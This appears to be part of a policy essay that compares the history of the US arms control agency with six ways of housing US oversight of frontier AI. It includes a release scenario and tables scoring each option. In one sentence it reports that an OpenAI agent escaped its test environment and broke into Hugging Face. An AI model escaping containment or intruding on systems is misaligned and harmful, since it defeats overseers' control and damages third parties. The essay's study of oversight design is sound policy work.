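| 2001–08 | State Department | George W. Bush disliked formal arms control | A 2002 treaty with Russia, and withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences |
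| 2009–10 | State Department | Obama wanted a treaty | New START |

Results correlated more closely with what the president wanted than with where the arms control staff worked. But Carter wanted an agreement as much as any president and still could not get his treaty through the Senate. Relations with Moscow also mattered. Khrushchev became interested in a test ban after the missile crisis, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 largely ended whatever chance Carter's treaty had.

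The directors' standing also changed. William Foster had been Deputy Secretary of Defense before he ran ACDA. Kenneth Adelman, who became director in 1983, faced accusations at his confirmation hearings of being an arms control lightweight. Reason's *Good Sense, Bad Delivery* (1990), a review of Adelman's memoir, calls the charge unfair but concedes that his training was more in African affairs and English literature.

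By the end of the 1980s, ACDA's rivals in the State Department had at least as much arms control expertise as it did, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The State Department and Arms Control* (1989). The paper also observed that most ACDA directors had survived policy fights by allying with the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Heritage wanted to reduce State's influence and proposed moving some of its arms control work to ACDA, so it had no obvious reason to understate the agency's expertise. Three years later, the Stimson Center found that ACDA still had an edge only in areas such as chemical disarmament, nuclear nonproliferation and multilateral diplomacy.

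A separate agency did not change who ran the process either. In *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler, 2001), officials who had served presidents from Eisenhower to Clinton compared their experiences. Destler opened by describing a pattern in several administrations, in which the NSC was the centre of policymaking while someone else, often the Secretary of State, negotiated.

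*Armed for Arms Control?*, Dalton's dissertation at George Washington University, comes closest to a direct test. It compares ACDA's role in the SALT and START talks with the State Department's role in New START. Dalton concludes that an agency like ACDA can supply expertise the government lacks but generally struggles to influence major decisions. A separate mission and a legal mandate were not enough, particularly when the subject was ideologically charged. Expertise, the director's relationships with other senior officials and the president's confidence mattered more than "moving boxes on the organization chart".

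Dalton's three cases are all talks about long-range nuclear weapons, which presidents follow closely. ACDA did its strongest work on the Nonproliferation Treaty and the chemical weapons ban, so the comparison probably understates what a separate agency can do on subjects presidents follow less closely.

### New START, negotiated from inside the State Department

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, is the best evidence that a separate agency was not necessary. The chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, was an assistant secretary of state. She also led the department's verification bureau, as she explained in a speech that August, *Exploring the Many Facets of Deterrence* (Gottemoeller, 2010).

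Gottemoeller had unusually clear instructions. In April 2009 President Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, agreed on a short document that told both teams to negotiate reductions in long-range weapons and left out missile defence. The existing treaty, START, would expire in December, which gave them eight months. START had taken nine years and six American chief negotiators, according to Brooks (2021), the last of the six, in *How to Succeed at Arms Control Despite Tough Odds*. Gottemoeller's team missed the deadline by about four months.

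A committee in Washington, led by Lynn Rusten, turned the departments' views into formal instructions for the delegation in Geneva, a process called backstopping. If the departments disagree, the NSC staff can settle the dispute. Brooks says there were few serious disagreements, a rarity in American arms control. When the Russians stalled, Gottemoeller asked for help from a military officer instead of a more senior diplomat. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met his Russian counterpart in Geneva, which showed both governments that the American military supported the treaty.

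Mullen also helped with the Senate, where the treaty needed 67 votes. He suggested winning over Colin Powell, a former Secretary of State and chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In Carnegie Council's *Negotiating the New START Treaty* (2021), Gottemoeller recalls Powell questioning her for half an hour at the White House before he agreed to support the treaty.

Her own access to decisions was worse than this suggests. She told a Chatham House audience that she came in as an outsider who had not worked on Obama's campaign, and that she had relied too much on official channels, which "just wasn't working". Senior political officials kept telling her she would never succeed. Brooks adds that the White House never gave her the rank of ambassador, which foreign negotiators take as a sign that someone can speak for their government. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton defended her against White House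 criticism, so in this case the host department protected its embedded unit.

Brooks acknowledges being a friend of Gottemoeller, and much of the other evidence is Gottemoeller's own account. But both report enough problems to be credible, and the treaty shows that a unit inside the State Department could deliver a major agreement.

The conditions for New START were very favourable, though. The president, the Secretary of State and the military all wanted the treaty, so nobody on the team had to persuade State to accept something it opposed. A guest on an IGCC podcast described a narrow window in which American and Russian interests aligned, after years of each side wanting arms control at different times. Gottemoeller's two jobs also made her responsible for both closing the deal and judging whether the United States could verify it, the conflict of interest Holum later complained about.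 Combining these roles did not prevent a treaty, but that does not show the combination is safe.

Brooks thinks the government's ability to negotiate had "completely atrophied" by 2009 and that a follow-on treaty would require rebuilding it. No such treaty followed, and New START expired in February 2026. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told Zubenko (*A New Strategic Reality*, 2026) that a small circle in the White House now makes policy without the usual consultation between departments. He also said the United States did not respond to a Russian proposal until the day after New START expired. A separate agency like ACDA might not have helped much, since Nixon's White House bypassed ACDA in the same way.

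### Who tells ACDA's story

Most favourable accounts of ACDA come from people who worked there, including Graham, Holum and Goodby. They know the agency best, but their reputations and friendships are tied to it.

In 2008 Graham told a Senate subcommittee that the 2002 treaty with Russia "called for no reductions". Gottemoeller, who also spent her career in arms control, told Chatham House that it brought the number of deployed warheads on each side down from 6,000 to about 2,200. Both descriptions are defensible, because the treaty required the two countries to take warheads out of service but not to destroy any. Still, a senator who heard only Graham would have had a poor idea of what the treaty did.

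Goodby's accounts of ACDA's role have varied. According to the summary of his 2017 essay, Kennedy might not have concluded the test ban without the agency. Goodby and Koplow (2021), in *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization*, give it "the lion's share of the credit" for a list of successes that starts with the test ban. Goodby's remark about ACDA's negative role comes from a paraphrase in The GW Hatchet, a student newspaper, and may be a mistake because it fits so badly with both essays.

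These witnesses are most useful when they concede something, because a former director has little reason to invent a point that weakens his own case. Graham wants the agency back but admits that its effectiveness always depended on personalities. Holum thinks the merger failed, yet he praises Obama's "exceptional team" at State and calls New START a major achievement.

Duncan Clarke's *Politics of Arms Control* (1979) is a useful check because Clarke examined the agency's effectiveness twenty years before the merger, when nobody had a part in it to defend. He had already raised the question in a 1975 article for the Foreign Service Journal, "Arms Control and Disarmament Agency: Effective?" The book can help explain the contrast between Foster's years and the mid-1970s, but it predates the merger and so cannot show its effects.

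Critics of arms control raise a deeper problem. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings* (2025) calls it a myth that other countries will show restraint if the United States does, and accuses arms control supporters of using fear of an arms race to delay modernising American nuclear weapons. If they are right, a more influential ACDA would have done more harm, and some of its celebrated successes were mistakes.

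Studying how agencies are organised cannot settle that dispute. People disagree in the same way about whether delaying a powerful AI model makes the United States safer or lets China catch up. If the two sides judge an AI body by how many models it delayed, one will see success and the other failure. They could more easily agree on whether its findings were accurate and reached decision-makers in time.

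### How overseeing AI differs

The weapons ACDA dealt with belonged to governments. An American president who wanted to limit them could order it, or sign a treaty and ask the Senate to approve it, and ACDA's job was to persuade him. Private companies own frontier models, so somebody also needs the power to make a company hand over records or hold back a release. ACDA never had such power, so the nuclear and offshore drilling regulators are better evidence of whether a standalone agency would use it well.

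ACDA also stayed small by leaving most of the practical work to others. Goodby and Koplow point out that the 1961 Act allowed the agency to run inspection systems itself, but it never took on that large and expensive job. They think ACDA would have lost its focus on a single mission if it had. An AI body can't avoid the equivalent work, because its main job is testing models. It would need far more money and computing power, and would probably lose some of the speed that Goodby and Koplow admired in an agency of about 200 people.

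AI also changes faster than the weapons ACDA dealt with. Negotiating New START took about a year, or fifteen months by Brooks's count, which is long enough for twelve to fifteen of the 30-day government reviews that companies can now request. This difference in pace weakens Graham's best argument for a separate agency, which is that a later director can revive it after a president sidelines it. ACDA took a few years to recover from the cuts of 1973, and the missiles it worked on were still there. An AI testing body that lost its staff for that long would miss several generations of models.

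Missiles are also easier to count than a model's abilities are to measure. New START limits each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, gives every missile a unique identifier and lets inspectors check how many warheads a particular missile carries. No similar unit exists for how much a model helps an amateur build a weapon. An AI agency's findings will therefore be easier to dispute, and its reputation for accuracy will matter even more than ACDA's did.

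### Where the comparison holds

Other features of ACDA's situation carry over well to AI. The subject is technical, much of the evidence is secret, and larger departments have other aims. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who know how to test frontier models lack power, which is held by people who often can't evaluate the models. Gerard Smith had a similar problem because he understood the missiles but Kissinger controlled the talks.

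Opponents of arms control warned that limits would help the Soviet Union, and many policymakers now similarly see AI rules mainly in terms of competition with China. That makes AI another ideologically charged subject, and Dalton found that a legal mandate did least to make an agency effective on such subjects.

ACDA's record is most relevant to talks with China. American and Chinese officials held a first round on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the change of administration. The Asia Society briefing attributes this mainly to staffing, since generalists from the NSC and State ran the American side without the support of a technical institution. A new president with different priorities could explain it just as well. The briefing describes State's arms control officials as a natural choice for discussing military stability with China, but expresses doubt that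 an arms control framework would work for testing and releasing commercial models, because so much money is at stake.

### Proposals to bring the agency back

Several people have proposed reviving ACDA. Graham considered a new independent agency the best solution in 2008, and Ratz recommended one in 2013. Reif (2008), in *Fact Sheet on Strengthening Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, expected the necessary law to take several years. Holum saw much merit in re-creating ACDA as it was but doubted that it was practical.

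Two of the proposals mention AI. In The Hill's *Bring back the Arms Control Agency*, Yale professor Paul Bracken lists AI among the technologies of a new arms race. He calculates that buying 599 new missiles instead of 600 would pay for a revived agency. He also says other departments could not ignore or sideline the old ACDA, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the SALT talks. Goodby and Koplow suggest a Cooperative Threat Reduction Agency that would cover cyber weapons, space and AI as well as nuclear arms. If Congress was too busy to create it at once, the president could start with a special assistant in the White House.

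Both proposals cover military technology, such as weapons that choose their own targets, and agreements between states. Neither describes a body that could inspect a company's unreleased model. They support giving arms control experts a role in AI diplomacy, but offer only weak support for a standalone regulator of AI companies.

In 1993 Halsted suggested a more modest arrangement that fits AI better, in which State might handle negotiations while an independent team did research and gave technical support. Goodby later proposed something similar at a panel discussion, a research establishment "staffed with high quality scientists". At the same event, the former ambassador Robert Gallucci worried that a research agency that rarely made policy would lower the quality of the debate. Gottemoeller preferred solutions that were "not so all-encompassing" as a new ACDA, such as hiring more technical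 experts at State. In June 2026 decision-makers seem to have paid little attention to the AI testing centre's research, which supports Gallucci's concern. An independent research body would therefore need a legal right to a response from decision-makers.

### What separation seems to have bought

Cases in which the State Department itself was opposed are more useful for judging separation than New START and the test ban, because the president wanted both of those agreements. ACDA, working outside the department, argued for the Nonproliferation Treaty and against State's plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, and won. When State's own nonproliferation experts opposed the nuclear agreement with India from inside the department, they lost.

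Two cases can't prove much, especially since the fleet had problems of its own and Bush was committed to the Indian agreement. But the contrast between them fits the original reason for creating ACDA better than the general record does. Separation seems to have helped when experts had to keep giving a powerful department unwelcome advice, but it did much less to make a president listen.

For AI, the equivalent case is a test result that the host department would rather not publish, such as one showing that a model it has been promoting abroad can help an amateur make a weapon. The testers need protection when this happens, either through a separate agency or through strong legal rights inside a department. Graham and Reif would also have the Senate confirm only leaders who support the agency's mission. That would be a mistake for a testing body, because a department that disliked a result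 could dismiss it as the opinion of people chosen for their views.

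## Comparing the places on offer: a worked example for the United States

Lawmakers, campaigners and the White House have suggested at least six places to put American oversight of frontier AI. The choice matters most when the people in charge dislike a test result. None of the relevant bills had become law by early December 2026, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January.

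### The six options

The least disruptive option is to leave the testing centre in NIST and write it into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would do this and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre could run classified and unclassified tests, but only on models that companies agreed to share, and it would have no regulatory power. Its director would gain the right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send findings directly to the National Security Council.

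The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the bill's $20 million a year is too little. He offered amendments to raise the figure to $100 million and to remove a limit on specially paid experts, then withdrew both. MeriTalk reports that four senators, two from each party, introduced a bill in February that would also write the centre into law.

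A more ambitious option is a separate office in the Commerce Department that licenses outside auditors. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed this in a June draft called the Great American AI Act. The testing centre would have certified the auditors that large developers had to hire, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft also authorised $100 million a year over three years for the centre, FedScoop reports. But it lost the support of most Democrats because it would have overridden many state AI laws, according to Transformer.

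In July the same two members introduced a successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the auditors but does not mention the testing centre. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors, and each of the largest developers would have to retain one. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of one incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

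LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee session in September and for new language on containing AI models.

Some members of Congress have had preliminary conversations about moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while the War Department has more expertise in military use and the State Department in diplomacy. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would have the defense secretary write reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its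 oversight*). The bill would give the Pentagon more information about the models it uses without moving the centre.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a standalone agency. Its commissioners would come from both parties and serve staggered terms, and fees from the companies would fund their work. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Data centres and people building applications would need licences too, and an expert board could order a dangerous model to be shut down. ControlAI would also ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, though Congress could adopt the agency's structure without the ban.

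ControlAI accepts that Congress might choose Energy, Homeland Security or the present location instead. It advises against Defense and the intelligence agencies because legal rules on how they deal with Americans would make it hard for the centre to work with American companies. Energy therefore looks like the best of the three departments, so it represents them in the comparison below.

An industry body modelled on FINRA also remains possible, although the administration's draft order stalled in August.

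The last option is already in operation. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

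In December the six companies in the White House accord also promised to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of the year, according to Stan. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have urged the Force's chair, Jay Clayton, to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

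Congressional interest in AI safety grew after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A House bill introduced that month would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety in November (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

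### One hard case

Suppose a company plans to release a model in two weeks. Testers find that it can coach an amateur through the hardest step in making a dangerous virus. The company replies that the test was unrealistic, and the president wants the release to go ahead.

| Option | Who learns of it | Who can delay the release | Who can overrule a delay | Who tells Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
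| Centre in NIST | The centre, its superiors in Commerce and, if the director chooses, the National Security Council | The company, unless Commerce finds another law to use | The president | Nobody has to |
| Commerce office and auditors | The auditor and, within 72 hours, the Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, for 45 days at first | The president, through the Secretary, or a court | The government must send Congress any order, but no order means no notice |
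| Centre in Energy | The centre and the Energy Secretary | The company, unless Congress adds a new power | The president | Nobody has to |
| Standalone regulator | The commissioners | The commissioners, by withholding a licence, or the expert board | The president, by dismissing commissioners | Nobody has to, though a dissenting commissioner might |
| Industry body | Its staff, its board and probably its supervisor | The body, once testing is compulsory | The supervisor, under pressure from the president | Nobody has to |
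| White House direction | The company's safety team, auditor and board committee, and perhaps the Force | The company | The president, by pressing the company | Nobody has to |

In the NIST version, the centre might struggle to use its own result. If a company gives the centre information, the House text bars any government from using it to regulate the company's related activities. The company's lawyers could argue that a test of its unreleased model falls under that ban, so Commerce could not rely on the result to impose export controls. The government could answer that the result is its own work. But the argument might take longer than two weeks, and the company would have released the model by then.

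The FRONTIER Act gives auditors two routes, one of which applies when new information overturns an earlier favourable assessment. The auditor then has seven days to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer, and the developer has seven days to reply, which takes the process up to the planned release date. The auditor has another seven days to judge whether the proposed fixes are good enough, so that opinion could arrive a week after the release.

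The emergency route is faster. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

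This procedure would be far better than the improvised export controls of June, but the bill says the Secretary "may" issue an order, not that he must. If the president wants the release, the Secretary can do nothing. The bill does not clearly require him to explain a refusal or tell Congress about it. Some state attorneys general might hear about it, because the bill lets them opt in to receive auditors' reports and referrals. Under the summary's reading, no other federal official could then restrict the model on the same grounds.

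The bill also gives the government's own testers no formal way to raise a warning. If they found the danger before the auditor did, they would have to persuade the Secretary informally, much as they would today.

Licensing works differently because the company cannot release the model without approval. Suppose the five commissioners of a standalone regulator vote three to two against a licence. If the president dismisses one opponent, the vote is tied and there is still no licence. If he dismisses a second, the remaining three can approve it by two to one. He can do this within the fortnight, but he has to publicly dismiss two named people. In the other five versions, he can usually succeed by getting an official or a company to do nothing.

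The White House version has the fewest obstacles because the company's own auditor and board would handle the finding. Michael's reporting system may not cover the case, since there has been no leak or hack.

### Scoring the options

The scores below are the author's judgements, on a scale from 0 (very poor) to 3 (good), and a careful reader could score many of them a point higher or lower. They apply to each proposal as it stands, without improvements Congress might add. For time to set up, 3 means the body could be working within a few months.

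| Option | Expertise | Independence from industry | Independence from political control | Access to decisions | Access to information | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre in NIST | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Commerce office and auditors | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Centre in Energy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Standalone regulator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Industry body | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
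| White House direction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

On expertise, Energy gets 3 because its laboratories would add weapons scientists and supercomputers to the centre's testers. The industry body gets 3 because it could pay what AI companies pay. The NIST centre gets 2 because its staff are good but the bill allows only 15 experts on special pay. The centre has also lost Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. The standalone regulator gets 2 on the assumption that it would inherit the centre's staff. The Commerce office gets 1 because, as the same critique points out, the FRONTIER Act creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line, with no budget or special hiring powers. The Force gets 1 because its leaders would have to borrow testers.

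No option gets 3 for independence from industry. The Commerce office gets 2 because auditors must prove their independence to get a licence, although developers choose which auditor to hire. Energy gets 2 because promoting AI companies is not its main job, though the supercomputing agreement makes it their partner. The standalone regulator gets 2 because it could refuse a licence but would be funded by fees from a handful of companies. The NIST centre gets 1 because it needs a company's consent both to test a model and to publish what the company has told it. The industry body gets 0 because its members would fund it and help run it. White House direction gets 0 because the companies monitor themselves and hire their own auditors.

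On independence from political control, the standalone regulator scores 2 for its Senate-confirmed members from both parties and its own income. It would have scored 3 before the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*. The industry body also scores 2, since the president cannot dismiss its staff, though he can pressure its supervisor. The NIST centre scores 1 because the law would protect its existence for five years but not its director. The Commerce office scores 1 because the Secretary alone appoints the Under Secretary and can ignore the appointee's advice, though courts and state attorneys general have some role. Energy scores 1 because a law moving the centre there would give the centre some legal standing, but its head would still answer to a cabinet secretary. The Force scores 0, since the president set it up and can dissolve it.

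For access to decisions, the Commerce office gets 3 because an urgent finding must reach the one official who can stop the model. The standalone regulator also gets 3 because it makes the decision itself. The Force gets 3 because the vice president and the director of national intelligence belong to it. The NIST centre gets 2 because its director could join the discussion but could not demand an answer. Energy gets 1 because none of the seven officials who reportedly first discussed Mythos came from that department. The industry body gets 1 because it would depend on its supervisor to take its findings to the government.

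Compulsory powers matter most in the scores for information. The Commerce office gets 3 because its auditors could see unredacted records at any time, and the standalone regulator gets 3 because it could refuse a licence until it had seen enough. Energy has secret nuclear knowledge but gets 2 because it would depend on companies' cooperation. The industry body gets 2 because companies would probably show their own organisation a good deal, but it would lack secret intelligence. The Force also gets 2, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies but companies choose what to report. The NIST centre gets 1 because its access to companies is voluntary and it can only consult the agencies that hold the intelligence.

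For setup time, the Force gets 3 because it already exists, and the NIST centre gets 3 because its staff are in place and the bill allows 60 days for the legal change. The industry body gets 2 because companies could start a voluntary version within months, but only Congress could make it compulsory. The Commerce office gets 1 because neither it nor its auditors exist yet, and most of its rules would be due within 180 days of the law's passage. Energy gets 1 because nobody has introduced a bill and the staff would have to move. The standalone regulator gets 0 because it needs a major law, several Senate confirmations and a complete set of licensing rules, which would probably take two years or more.

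### Two sets of weights

The first set of weights is for someone who expects the greatest danger within a year and so cares most about speed. It multiplies the score for time by 3 and the scores for expertise and access to decisions by 2, and leaves the other scores unchanged. The second set is for someone who expects to need the body for decades and so cares more about its independence. It multiplies the scores for both kinds of independence by 3 and leaves the rest unchanged. The maximum is 30 points with either set.

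| Option | Speed first | Rank | Independence first | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre in NIST | 20 | 1 | 14 | 4= |
| Commerce office and auditors | 17 | 4= | 17 | 2 |
| Centre in Energy | 16 | 6 | 16 | 3 |
| Standalone regulator | 17 | 4= | 20 | 1 |
| Industry body | 18 | 3 | 14 | 4= |
| White House direction | 19 | 2 | 9 | 6 |

The NIST centre scores highest if speed matters most. Giving the most weight to independence instead puts the standalone regulator first and drops White House direction from second place to last. The Commerce office gets 17 points either way, which makes it a reasonable compromise for people who cannot agree on the weights.

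The margins are small enough that one disputed score can change the order. If *Slaughter* leaves the standalone regulator with only 1 point for independence from political control, its total under the second set drops to 17, the same as the Commerce office's. If the Commerce office could be ready soon enough to score 2 for time, it would tie with the NIST centre under the first set.

If time has a weight of *w* and every other criterion has a weight of 1, the NIST centre scores 7 + 3*w* and the standalone regulator scores 12, whatever *w* is. The NIST centre scores higher if *w* is greater than 5/3, so the choice between these two depends on whether a quick start is worth more than about 1.7 times as much as any other quality.

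Adding up scores has a serious flaw, because a high score in one column can make up for a zero in another. White House direction comes second on speed, but in the hard case nobody outside the company has the power to stop the model and nobody has a duty to tell Congress. The standalone regulator's zero stops mattering once the agency is running, so it is less damaging than a zero for independence, which lasts as long as the design does.

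### Mixed designs

Congress can combine rows of the table. The two House bills fit together fairly well because each has what the other lacks, government testers in one and a decision-maker in the other.

In a combined law, the centre would stay in NIST and report any finding of serious danger to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, the same deadline the FRONTIER Act sets for auditors. The Secretary would then have a week to issue an order or explain in writing why not, and the relevant committees would receive the finding and the Secretary's response that same day. In the hard case, Congress would hear by day 10, four days before the release. The president could still get the outcome he wanted, but he would have to defend the decision while there was still time to change it.

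The strongest objection to a combined law is that companies would stop being frank with the centre once its findings could hold up a release. The law would have to remove or narrow the ban on using companies' information for regulation, which exists to reassure them. Congress could end the centre's dependence on goodwill by giving it the same compulsory access that the FRONTIER Act gives auditors. This would only partly solve the problem, because a law can force a company to hand over records but can't make its engineers volunteer their concerns. Still, the centre seems more useful if officials must respond to its findings, even if it learns somewhat less from companies.

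Having the Commerce Secretary make the decision is also a problem, because the testers work for him. Congress could reduce this problem by giving the decision to another cabinet member, such as the Secretary of Homeland Security, though that person would know less about the companies.

Another mixed design would build on the accord, under which the six companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December. Congress could require those auditors to obtain a federal licence within, say, a year. This would save time, because the auditors would already know the companies' systems when the law took effect. But companies will have chosen them with no independence rules in force, and Congress may find it awkward to remove firms already doing the work. The FRONTIER Act offers a reasonable solution. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their test methods for approval,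 and they can lose their licences if models they have approved turn out to be unsafe. The Under Secretary can also order a second assessment to check the first. Congress would need to apply these rules to the existing auditors without exceptions and fund an office capable of rejecting some of them.

A staged design would start with the NIST centre, for a quick start, and make it independent later. Each stage would use the option that scored highest under one of the two sets of weights. The board that investigates aviation accidents followed a similar path, starting inside the Transportation Department before Congress separated it.

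The present NIST bill has a weak version of this idea. It allows but does not require the Commerce Secretary to study whether the centre should become a separate agency within the department, and a Secretary has little reason to recommend giving up control of a unit. The centre's legal basis would also expire after five years, so if Congress did nothing, the centre would lose its protection instead of gaining more.

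A better law would reverse that default by moving the centre out of the Commerce Department on a fixed date, perhaps three years after the law passes, unless Congress voted to keep it there. A year before that date, GAO, which does not answer to the Secretary, would report on whether the centre was ready to leave. The new agency would test and report on models but not license them. That limit would give its head a better chance of keeping some legal protection from dismissal.

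But a host department has little reason to invest in a unit it is about to lose. Commerce might leave posts empty or give the centre poor equipment, and good testers might leave before the move. Three years is also a long time in AI. A separate budget line would limit the neglect, and a head whose term ran past the separation date would have a personal reason to prepare for it. Nothing can stop a later Congress from cancelling the separation, but opponents would have to pass a new law to do so, while under the present bill they would only have to wait.
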